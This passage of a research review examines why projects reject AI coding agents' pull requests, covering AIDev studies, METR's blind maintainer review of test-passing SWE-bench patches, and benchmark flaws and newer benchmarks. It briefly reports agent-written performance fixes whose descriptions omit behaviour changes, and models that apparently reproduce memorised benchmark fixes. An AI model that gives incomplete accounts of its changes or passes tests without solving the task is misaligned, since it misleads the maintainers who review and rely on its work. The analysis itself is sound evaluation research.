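Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, show that such a mixture can reverse a result. They used a later edition of AIDev, with 71,677 pull requests up to October 2025 and a sixth agent, Google Jules. Projects merged 55.6% of the pull requests that had a commit line crediting a co-author and 77.5% of those without one, a difference of 22 percentage points. But Codex, whose pull requests usually get merged, almost never adds the line. When Yu and colleagues excluded Codex, the merge rate was 24 points higher for pull requests with the line than for those without it.

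The overall merge rate fell from 71.5% to 67.6% in this later edition, while Copilot's share of the pull requests rose from 15% to 33%. If the agents had kept their earlier shares, their new merge rates would average about 72.5%, slightly higher than before. Differences between two studies' pooled merge rates or rejection reasons can therefore reflect the mix of agents in each study.

### Two readings of the same rejected fixes

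Two teams happened to label samples from largely the same population, so comparing their results gives some idea of how much the labels depend on the annotators. Abujadallah and colleagues sampled from 1,497 rejected fixes. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* adds 616 by Codex to the same fixes, for a total of 2,113, and its annotators read 326 of them.

The two sets of results differ widely. Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for rejection in 49.3% of their sample. The other team recorded 4.0% as closed without a rationale and 4.6% as never reviewed. Another pull request had made the fix unnecessary in 5.9% of one sample and 22.1% of the other.

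Including Codex can't account for the gap in unexplained cases. Codex wrote 29% of the larger population, so a random sample of 326 should include about 95 of its pull requests. Even if the annotators had found a reason for all of those, the 28 rejections without a rationale or review would make up only 12% of the rest.

A likelier explanation is that the second team looked further. Its annotators followed links from each pull request to the issue it was meant to fix, and checked whether another merged pull request had closed that issue. This can show what happened even when nobody explained it in the pull request thread. The annotators also spent about 100 hours on the labels and reached an agreement (kappa) of 0.82. Abujadallah and colleagues reached 0.605, and a third author had to settle 93 of their 306 labels. However, the second paper's breakdown of reasons by agent does not add up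 to its totals.

Tracing linked issues recovers missing information, but it can also suggest the wrong reason for a rejection. Suppose a maintainer sees that the agent's fix is wrong, writes a correct one and closes the agent's version without comment. An annotator will find that another pull request resolved the issue and accurately record the agent's fix as superseded, even though the maintainer rejected it because of the defect. Some of the 22.1% could be of this kind, and so could some of the 142 duplicates that Ehsani and colleagues counted. Timestamps would help to tell the cases apart, because a competing fix opened before the agent's can't have been a response to it.

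The second team's counts also suggest that the agent's share is near half. Failed tests, incorrect or incomplete fixes, and build and deployment failures account for 126 of 326 rejections. Excluding the unexplained, unreviewed and timed-out cases makes this 126 of 268, or 47%. This figure relies less on inference from the checks, because the annotators report that reviewers explicitly named failing tests as the main reason in the 59 cases labeled as failed tests.

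At the other extreme, Nakashima and colleagues left 67.9% of rejections unexplained, although their sample is less comparable because it covers all kinds of changes. The share of rejections without a reason depends partly on how often maintainers give reasons and partly on how far the annotators were prepared to search for and infer them.

### Human involvement in merged pull requests

Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests to see how much help the agents had needed. In 288 of them (79.1%), they found no commits by reviewers and no feedback loop (a reviewer asking for something and the agent revising its work). Human involvement was visible in 56 (15.4%). Half of these contained a feedback loop, and in the other half a reviewer edited the code directly. The evidence for the remaining 20 was missing or ambiguous.

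The help was mostly with missing tests, CI configuration and project conventions rather than the core of the change. In one case, a reviewer corrected Copilot's pull request to Primer ViewComponents, GitHub's library of interface components, and merged it without sending it back to the agent.

Nearly all the visible reviewer involvement was on pull requests from two agents. Reviewers stepped in on 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and 25 of Devin's 107, but on only one of Codex's 167. The difference is probably due to where people inspect the work. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, as *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* explains, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. That developer may have read the code, asked for changes or thrown away several attempts before opening the pull request, and none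 of this appears on GitHub.

The 79.1% therefore doesn't show that agents completed four-fifths of these changes on their own. It also seems to conflict with the finding by Watanabe and colleagues that 45% of merged Claude Code pull requests had further commits after submission. However, they counted commits by anyone, including the person who had launched the agent, whereas Peralta and colleagues looked for reviewers. The newer sample also has only eight merged pull requests by Claude Code.

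A merge without visible help doesn't guarantee sound code either. Rabbi and colleagues ran Semgrep, a tool that scans code for risky patterns, on each security-related change and on the version before it. Of the 675 pull requests, 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new warning, and projects merged many of these. More than a third of the 853 warnings concerned inefficient regular expressions (patterns for searching text), which an attacker can sometimes exploit to make a program hang. Some of these changes probably contained defects that reviewers missed, although a warning doesn't prove that a vulnerability exists. A count of rejection reasons can't include such missed defects.

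### Pull requests from 2026

All four studies describe agents from before August 2025. Raskin and colleagues collected data through the end of July 2026, but on a narrower question. They searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in a label or title, and found them in 76. Up to August 2025, there were never more than five such pull requests a month. The number peaked at 342 in May 2026.

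A table by Raskin and colleagues shows that maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the 1,779 pull requests the researchers could still read, or about a quarter, although their text says this was true of most. Of the 439, 339 come from two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers library and Click, a Python tool for building command-line programs. In the other 74 projects, only about 10% lacked a reason, so the missing reasons mostly reflect the habits of two teams.

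Where maintainers did give reasons, they seldom mentioned ordinary functional defects. They called 64 fixes incorrect and cited a failed build in 42 cases, together at most 6% of the sample. More often, they said the changes made no sense (122), had no value (92) or were duplicates (76). In another 117 cases, the only reason they gave was that the pull request looked AI-generated. These labels can overlap, and some of the changes that made no sense to a maintainer presumably didn't work either.

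These figures are not comparable with the roughly even split in the AIDev samples. A maintainer who receives a sensible fix with a bug will probably ask for a correction or close the pull request without calling it slop, so the search terms exclude many ordinary failures. The sample may also include code that people copied from a chatbot or wrote themselves, since only 14% of the contributors disclosed at the outset that they had used AI. Maintainers in 2026 were still rejecting AI contributions as pointless or redundant, but the sample doesn't show whether newer agents have fewer pull requests rejected for faulty code.

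## Rejected agent changes compared with rejected human changes

The studies so far show why projects reject agent pull requests, but not whether they reject human ones for different reasons. Older research on human pull requests and one direct comparison from 2026 suggest that most of the reasons apply to both. The clearest exception is that one product closes its own idle pull requests.

### Human rejections before coding agents

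Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014), in *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model*, studied 291 GitHub projects that had merged 84% of their pull requests. They read 350 of the apparently unmerged ones and recorded why each was not merged. The most common reason was that a newer pull request solved the problem better (18%).

Poor coordination or communication was given as the reason for 53% of the 350 rejections. In about half of these cases, someone else was changing the same part of the project at the same time. The other half were changes that the project didn't need or wanted to postpone, or that broke its contribution rules or failed its tests. Only 13% of the 350 were labelled as incorrect implementations, and that label also covered code that ignored the project's standards.

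Another 19% had actually been merged by routes that the researchers' software missed, and 15% had no discernible reason. Without those two groups, coordination problems make up 80% of the rejections and incorrect implementations 20%. Failed tests account for only 1% of the 350, perhaps because fewer projects at the time ran automated checks on every pull request.

In *Almost There*, Steinmacher, Pinto and colleagues (2018) surveyed people who had submitted changes to one of 21 popular projects, such as Rails and TensorFlow, but had never had one accepted there. Of the 335 who replied, 52 said their change duplicated other work or another change had replaced it, 45 said the team had a different vision for the project, and 37 said the project didn't need the change. Only 12 mentioned side effects.

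Of the contributors whose changes were rejected as duplicates, 13% disagreed with the decision, compared with 60% of those who cited a difference of vision. Another 25 contributors blamed a lack of interest from the maintainers, and 13 of those said the project had ignored them. None of the 21 maintainers who answered a separate survey gave this reason.

The survey's response rate was only 6.5%, and contributors may admit to a duplicate more readily than to a bad patch. However, the researchers also read 263 of the rejected pull requests, and duplication was again the most common reason for rejection, with 32 cases. The contributor's lack of experience or commitment came second, with 25. In some of these cases, the contributor stopped responding during the review, much as the people behind some agent pull requests do.

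### A direct comparison

Nakashima and colleagues applied the same labels to rejected pull requests from agents and from people. They took 109 from each of the five agents in AIDev and 109 from human authors, or 654 in all. Two annotators independently read each discussion, recorded one main reason for the rejection, and settled disagreements by talking them through.

The sample includes 109 rejected pull requests from each agent because the dataset had only that many from Claude Code. Equal groups make the agents easier to compare, but Claude Code makes up a fifth of the agent sample and only about 1.5% of the rejected agent pull requests in the dataset.

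The human group is also an imperfect baseline. According to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, AIDev's compilers drew it from the same popular projects and excluded any agent pull requests they had detected. It could still include undetected AI-written code. The original human sample came from projects with at least 500 stars, while the agent sample includes projects with as few as 100. Unlike Watanabe and colleagues, the researchers also did not match the two groups by author.

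The table below gives counts recovered from the published percentages. It combines two small categories for pull requests that nobody intended to merge.

| Recorded reason | Agents (of 545) | Humans (of 109) | Share of explained agent rejections | Share of explained human rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another solution | 50 (9.2%) | 17 (15.6%) | 30% | 41% |
| Inactivity | 41 (7.5%) | 3 (2.8%) | 24% | 7% |
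| Opened as an experiment or to run checks | 17 (3.1%) | 2 (1.8%) | 10% | 5% |
| Too large | 8 (1.5%) | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| Bugs or broken compatibility | 6 (1.1%) | 1 (0.9%) | 4% | 2% |
| Poor design | 5 (0.9%) | 6 (5.5%) | 3% | 15% |
| Obsolete | 4 (0.7%) | 6 (5.5%) | 2% | 15% |
| All other labels | 38 (7.0%) | 6 (5.5%) | 22% | 15% |
| No explanation | 376 (69.0%) | 68 (62.4%) | n/a | n/a |

Human pull requests were more likely than agent ones to be rejected in favor of another solution. The project didn't need or want the change in 63% of the explained human rejections and 38% of the explained agent ones, counting these cases together with changes that were obsolete, of no value or outside the project's interests.

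Much of that gap comes from timeouts and experiments, which don't show whether the project wanted the code. Without them, the shares are 72% for humans (26 of 36) and 58% for agents (64 of 111), and a difference this large could easily be chance (p is about 0.12). These figures provide no evidence that agents are especially prone to duplicated or unwanted work.

Recorded bugs are rare in both groups, at around 1% each. This doesn't mean the code was equally good, because the labels have no category for failed checks. A pull request that failed its tests and was closed without comment counts as unexplained.

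### Idle pull requests

Devin accounts for 35 of the 41 agent rejections labelled as inactivity. Those 35 make up 32.1% of Devin's sample, compared with 1.4% for the other four agents together and 2.8% for people. Nakashima and colleagues attribute the high figure to Devin's ability to close its own inactive pull requests automatically.

A person who loses interest in a change may leave the pull request open for months, which keeps it out of a sample of rejections. Devin closes similar abandoned pull requests, so they do enter the sample. The difference between 32.1% and 2.8% is far too large to be chance, but it is evidence about when Devin closes pull requests rather than how often its work stalls.

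The number of such closures can also change with the product's settings. Devin's *Stale PR Cleanup* describes a current template that checks weekly for idle pull requests and, depending on the case, reminds the author, updates the branch or closes the pull request. Customers set how long a pull request must be idle first.

Older bots that do much the same job can differ widely in how likely their changes are to be rejected. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) examines nf-core, a community that builds software pipelines for scientific data. Two bots, Dependabot and Renovate, send its projects routine updates to the libraries they use. After adjustment for other features, Dependabot's pull requests had 3.07 times the usual odds of closing without a merge, and Renovate's had 0.29 times, roughly a tenfold difference.

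Labeling a pull request inactive also doesn't explain why it stalled. *On Wasted Contributions* (2021) found that human contributors most often abandoned pull requests because they struggled with the maintainers' comments, received no review, or couldn't resolve failed checks or merge problems. Any of these could have led to one of Devin's 35 closures. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (Rahman, Akter and colleagues, 2026) recommends that bots consider the cause before acting on a stalled pull request.

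### Seven reasons recorded only for agents

Nakashima and colleagues report that seven of their labels occur only among agent pull requests. But the sample has five times as many agent rejections as human ones, so a rare reason will often be missing from the human group by chance. If a reason has nothing to do with who wrote the code and turns up k times, the probability that every case belongs to an agent is:

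P = (545/654) × (544/653) × … (k factors)

For a reason that appears once, this is 83%. For one that appears eight times, it is still 23%.

| Label | Agent cases | Probability of no human case | Earlier evidence from human pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too large | 8 | 23% | No separate category |
| Not sure | 8 | 23% | Not a reason for rejection |
| No added value | 6 | 33% | "Superfluous" in Gousios and colleagues |
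| Agent couldn't reach needed information | 2 | 69% | Can apply only to agents |
| Deferred | 2 | 69% | "Deferred" in Gousios and colleagues |
| No confidence in AI-generated code | 1 | 83% | Mainly applies to agents |
| More complex than warranted | 1 | 83% | "Not an optimal solution" in Steinmacher and colleagues |

By the same calculation, chance alone would leave about six of the 17 labels other than "no explanation" with no human cases, which is close to the seven observed. A reason would have to appear about 17 times for its absence from the human group to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

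"Not sure" means the annotators couldn't interpret the comments, so it isn't a reason for rejection. Deferral and lack of value already appeared among rejected human changes in 2014, at 8% and 6% of the sample. The researchers warn that they may have too few explained cases to support strong claims about differences between the groups.

Of the seven, size is the most plausible real difference, but mainly for Claude Code, which wrote seven of the eight pull requests that were too large. Seven out of 109 against none out of 109 would be unusual if the two groups were alike (p ≈ 0.014), although this comparison was chosen after the results were known. The difference fits Watanabe and colleagues' finding that Claude Code's changes were about twice as long as those the same people wrote themselves.

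Some older evidence also suggests that size worked differently for people. Steinmacher and colleagues found that newcomers' rejected changes tended to be smaller than merged ones, with a median of 3 added lines against 7.5. Ehsani and colleagues found a weak tendency for agents' rejected changes to be larger than merged ones. But newcomers often send tiny corrections that maintainers consider more trouble than they are worth, so the two results concern rather different contributors.

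The evidence that size accounts for a larger share of agent rejections than human rejections is weaker for agents in general. Weighting each agent by its number of rejections in the dataset would lower the share of agent rejections due to size from 1.5% to about 0.5%. None of the 109 human rejections were for size, but the true human share could still be as high as 2.7%.

### Filtering out unexplained rejections

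Because 444 of the 654 rejections had no explanation, Nakashima and colleagues looked for simple rules that could remove such cases before anyone reads them. They recommend two filters:

- Filter A removes a pull request if its author closed it within 7 days.
- Filter B removes a pull request if it closed within 45 days and the person who closed it left no comment.

The researchers measured each filter's precision (how often its classification is right) and recall (the share of cases in a class that it finds), giving explained and unexplained rejections equal weight in the averages. Filter A scores about 69% on both, while Filter B scores 73.0% on precision and 74.5% on recall.

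These averages hide a large difference in what the filters discard. They imply that Filter A removes about 355 of the 444 unexplained rejections and 88 of the 210 explained ones, while Filter B removes about 232 unexplained rejections and seven explained ones. Unexplained cases still make up about 42% of the rejections left after Filter A and 51% after Filter B.

Filter B seems the better choice for studying reasons, since few cases come with an explanation. Filter A could also distort the results. For example, if a contributor opens an oversized change, apologises and closes it the same day, the reason is clear, but Filter A would discard the case. Filter B would keep it because the person who closed the pull request left a comment.

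Filter A may also work differently across agents, because only Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts. If a developer silently closes a Codex pull request, the same account opened and closed it, but with a Copilot pull request the accounts differ, and the filter will miss the closure unless researchers link them.

The researchers tested both filters on the same 654 pull requests they had used to design them, so the filters may perform worse on new data. They save annotators time but cannot recover missing reasons, so the remaining rejections are only those that somebody chose to explain.

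### Which differences hold up

This sample clearly shows only one difference in a recorded reason, which is Devin's inactivity. It also shows that some agents' rejections are less likely to come with an explanation than others'. The unexplained share is between 81% and 83% for Codex, Copilot and Cursor, 62.4% for humans, and 49.5% for both Devin and Claude Code. The pooled agent share of 69.0% does not show this split, and its difference from the human share could be chance (p is about 0.18).

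The reason for the split is less clear. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a study of 3.3 million pull requests, found that the most important factor in the decision was whether the submitter also integrated the change. Developers who discard their own agent's work have nobody to explain it to, which could account for many of the unexplained rejections of Codex and Cursor changes. But Claude Code also works through the developer's account, and rejections of its changes are explained much more often.

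Poor design and obsolescence make up a larger share of human rejections than of agent rejections, but the evidence is only suggestive. Each label has six human cases, compared with five agent cases for poor design and four for obsolescence, in an agent group five times as large. Either difference would be unlikely by chance if it were the only one tested (p is about 0.01 or lower, even among explained rejections alone), but there were 17 labels to compare, and "obsolete" overlaps with "another solution". Maintainers may also explain a design problem to a person who can learn from it, but close an agent's pull request with the same problem without explanation.

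The sample can't show how often distrust of AI leads to rejection, because maintainers who know that code is AI-written may judge it differently without saying so. The only recorded case in the sample appears to be a Claude Code change to GRDB, a database library, whose owner criticised the code and promised to "name and shame such contributions" with a "SLOP" label.

The sample also cannot show whether agents duplicate other work more or less often than people do. Because some rejections were unexplained, the share due to another solution could be anywhere from 9% to 78% for agents and from 16% to 78% for humans.

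## Maintainers' blind review of patches that pass the tests

Projects often close pull requests without explanation, so studies of GitHub can't establish how often the code itself was the reason. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an experiment that avoids this problem. METR paid maintainers to review AI-written patches that had already passed a benchmark's tests, didn't tell them who had written each patch, and asked for a reason whenever they rejected one.

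METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-generated patches that pass the tests. Many of the rejections were for functional defects that the tests had missed, so the figure doesn't measure how often maintainers reject working code for its style or fit.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The patches were written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 already-fixed issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, the AI model receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch.

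An automated grader then runs two sets of tests, which the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set already pass on the old code, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. The patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

OpenAI released this set in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of the older benchmark SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and 500 problems remained.

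The grader doesn't measure whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions. Its tests come from the human pull request that fixed the issue, so they cover the cases one developer thought worth checking.

### The blind review

METR recruited four active maintainers. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems.

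The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted each problem once, and together they produced 265 patches that passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed all of these and 31 that had failed, for a total of 296.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged. METR told them that some patches were written by people, but not which ones.

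Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and estimated how much progress it made towards a version the project could merge. METR spread competing patches for the same issue over several rounds and found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient when they saw an issue again.

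METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found that the grader had failed a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of issues with this error extends to about 19%.

### Correcting for reviewer noise

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged every one of them. Code review is partly a matter of taste, and even a good patch will sometimes meet a reviewer who wants it done differently. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

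adjusted score = share of attempts that maintainers accept / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 50%. Human patches score 100% by definition.

Before this adjustment, the models scored an average of 34.9 percentage points higher with the automated grader than with the maintainers. After it, the gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), still too large to be plausibly due to chance.

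Both gaps are shares of all attempts, including those that failed the tests. Since a little over half of the attempts passed, the gaps imply that maintainers rejected about 60% of the test-passing patches, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR rounds the adjusted figure to "roughly half". LeadDev, a trade publication, reported that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the unadjusted figures.

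The division is right only if maintainers never accept bad patches, but they probably accept some. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 agent-written performance fixes that projects had merged. Nine either didn't significantly speed up the main workload or slowed it down, and 14 changed the program's behavior in ways the description didn't mention.

To allow for this, let m be the share of test-passing patches that really are good enough to merge, and f the chance that a maintainer accepts one that isn't. The share that maintainers accept is then

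a = 0.68m + f(1 − m)

Maintainers accept about 40% of the AI-generated patches that pass the tests, but they also reject some good patches. METR's adjustment accounts for this and assumes that they never accept a bad patch, which puts the share that isn't good enough at 41%. If maintainers accept one bad patch in ten, that share rises to 48%. "Roughly half" is therefore a reasonable summary, although METR's own figure is somewhat lower.

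The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%. Under METR's method, that range would put the adjusted share of refusals between about 26% and 50%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers' progress estimates depend less on borderline decisions. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to something they could merge, compared with about 60% of the AI patches that passed the tests. Fussiness over finishing touches is unlikely to explain this difference.

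The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the larger gap for pytest may just reflect a strict maintainer.

### Functional faults behind the refusals

Maintainers could give one of three main reasons for refusing a patch:

- Core functionality: the patch doesn't solve the problem in the issue, or its solution has bugs.
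- Breaks other code: the patch damages something unrelated to the issue.
- Code quality: the code is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

The first two are functional defects. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. A good deal of the rejected code passed the tests but didn't work, so it would be wrong to say that maintainers reject half of all working AI code.

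A patch can pass the tests and still be wrong if the tests cover too few cases. Suppose the tests for a leap-year fix only try dates in 2020 and 2024. A patch that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes them, but a maintainer who reads the code can notice that it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more of its test-passing patches for faults in core functionality. They accepted Claude Opus 4's patches about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

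The change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 illustrates why rejections for poor quality can become more common as models improve. Style can become the main reason for rejecting a patch once the code works, because a patch that doesn't work fails the tests before anyone considers its style.

The experiment excludes most of the other reasons for rejection described so far. The project had wanted each issue fixed, and no competing fix had come first. The changes were small, with the human patches averaging about 17 lines, and reviewers never had to wait for a contributor to answer a question.

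### Conditions that hurt or helped the AI patches

Maintainers who didn't accept a patch requested changes, which in ordinary review often leads to a revision rather than a closed pull request. METR didn't give the models a chance to revise, so some of the rejected patches would probably have been merged after another round or two of review.

The human patches, by contrast, were final versions that had already been through review. Maintainers may also have recognised some of them, which would raise the 68% baseline and make the models look worse. METR also paid a bonus to maintainers whose peers rated their reviews highly, which could have encouraged them to look harder for faults than usual.

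The models also worked with fairly basic software. METR took their patches from runs by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI upgraded its set-up in February 2026, after those runs, and scores improved significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

Other conditions favoured the AI patches. METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, though many projects would insist on having them, and removed stray debugging files from the patches before the review. The maintainers also knew the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them more trusting. They didn't know which patches were AI-written, and reviewers who do know may apply a different standard.

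The lack of CI could have made maintainers either more or less likely to accept a patch. They might miss a style violation that a linter would have caught, or hesitate over a change that a full set of checks would have cleared. The age of the issues is less of a problem for comparing human and AI patches, because maintainers judged both against old versions of their projects.

These conditions matter most for interpreting "refused". The study provides strong evidence that a patch can pass SWE-bench Verified's tests without being ready to merge as submitted, but only weak evidence about how many such patches a project would ultimately reject.

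### Weak evidence that acceptance improves more slowly

After adjustment, the automated grader's scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' scores. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

The trend is based on only five models, and it also depends on which models and projects are included. Without GPT-5, every remaining model was the best on the benchmark when it came out, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. The gap narrowed over time in scikit-learn but widened in Sphinx and pytest.

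Even if the gap really is widening, the quality of test-passing patches may not be getting worse. METR's adjusted and unadjusted trends imply that the grader's scores rose by about 28 points a year and the maintainers' adjusted scores by about 18. If maintainers had always rejected 42% of test-passing patches, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year because more patches passed. The observed widening of 9.6 points a year is therefore consistent with a constant rejection rate, or even a slightly falling one.

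METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests (95 issues) | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
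| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length. The estimates also appear to use the maintainers' unadjusted decisions. If so, ordinary reviewer noise accounts for part of the difference between the last two columns.

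Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, argues that even a tenfold gap of this kind closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder. This is plausible, but it depends on acceptance by maintainers improving about as fast as the capabilities that automated tests measure, and five models are too few to confirm that.

### METR's smaller study of harder tasks

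METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found an even worse result on larger tasks. METR gave 18 issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue.

The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four passing patches all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other faults in code quality, and one had a fault in its core functionality.

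One task asked for a function that extracts a section of text by counting the characters a reader sees, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The human version calls another function to count the characters, then steps through the text until it reaches the end of the requested section. The agent wrote its own helper, which records every character boundary, and added three input checks that the human version doesn't have. Tests of the function's output would not detect either addition, but a maintainer has to decide whether the extra code belongs in the project.

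METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each of the 15 patches mergeable, or 26 minutes for those that passed the tests. The second figure is about a third of the time the original work took. The estimates came from METR's staff rather than the projects' maintainers, and METR calls them very rough.

The 2025 result is compatible with the later one, though it looks much harsher. The 2025 changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. In 2025, METR also counted missing tests against the agent, which alone would have ruled out all four patches that passed the tests. With only four such patches, a result of zero is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 60%.

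### The decline of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

METR's study is about code that passes tests when it shouldn't, but SWE-bench Verified's tests can also fail code that should pass. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

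Some of the tests require details that aren't in the issue. The tests for a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that fixes the issue but gives its function a different name fails. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the description covers only one of the three bugs tested.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the original human fixes or task descriptions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now rates it "Flawed".

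Overly strict tests would lead METR to count some acceptable patches as refused, which would exaggerate the gap. Memorised fixes would make the gap look smaller, since maintainers are likely to accept a copy of the patch their project merged. Neither flaw can explain why maintainers found bugs in patches that had passed the tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks come from larger changes, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the code is either proprietary or under licences that make its use in training less likely. The share of its 731 public tasks solved by the best models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

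This benchmark turned out to have similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too lax, so an incomplete fix can pass. This was the problem that the engineers reviewing the tasks chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review by AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 4.1%.

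Stricter tests would catch some of the functional faults that METR's maintainers found. Code that works but doesn't suit the project would still pass, because both benchmarks test only behaviour.

### Benchmarks that grade whether a patch could be merged

Newer benchmarks try to measure what reviewers ask for beyond a working fix. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns requirements from real review comments into tests. One comment was about a change to Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. The change worked, but it altered a public interface that other programs relied on. The reviewer suggested adding a new parameter instead, and the contributor did so.

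He and colleagues used language models to find places in other projects where a similar requirement would make sense, and planted a bug in each place. Each of the 303 resulting tasks has one test for the bug and another for the requirement. Each task also comes with two sample fixes, one that passes only the bug test and one that passes both.

Four models produced 644 fixes that passed the bug test, but 221 of them (34%) violated a requirement that the researchers had stated in the task. When the researchers left the requirement out, about 49% of passing fixes violated it. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, stating the requirement cut violations from 45% to 30% of passing fixes and barely changed how many bugs the model fixed. The other three models fixed fewer bugs when given a requirement, though each attempted every task only once under each condition.

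Agents miss some requirements because nobody wrote them down, and stating them solves part of the problem. But among the fixes that worked, GPT-5.5 still ignored or misapplied nearly a third of the requirements it had been given.

The 49% doesn't confirm METR's "roughly half". He and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with an obvious fix that breaks the requirement, so violations are bound to be more common than in ordinary work. They also left out requests about naming, formatting and documentation. Many of the remaining requirements concern how a program reports errors, which some reviewers would regard as part of its function.

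Cognition, the company that makes Devin, built FrontierCode from 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). For each task, the maintainer lists what a patch must satisfy and marks as blockers the items that would stop a merge if the patch failed any one of them. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the items it meets.

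Automated tests check whether the patch works, and other automated checks can limit which files it touches and how many lines it changes. Tests the agent writes have to fail on the old code, because a test that passes before the fix can't detect the bug. A language model judges qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written criteria.

One task requires a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that a program should use to print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero even though it currently behaves correctly.

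In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published that October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on it, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8%, down from 53.3%.

A patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so these numbers don't measure the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. They also don't separate defects from other reasons for rejection, because a blocker can be either a failed test or a clumsy design. Cognition has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* marks that version of the benchmark "Not enough info".

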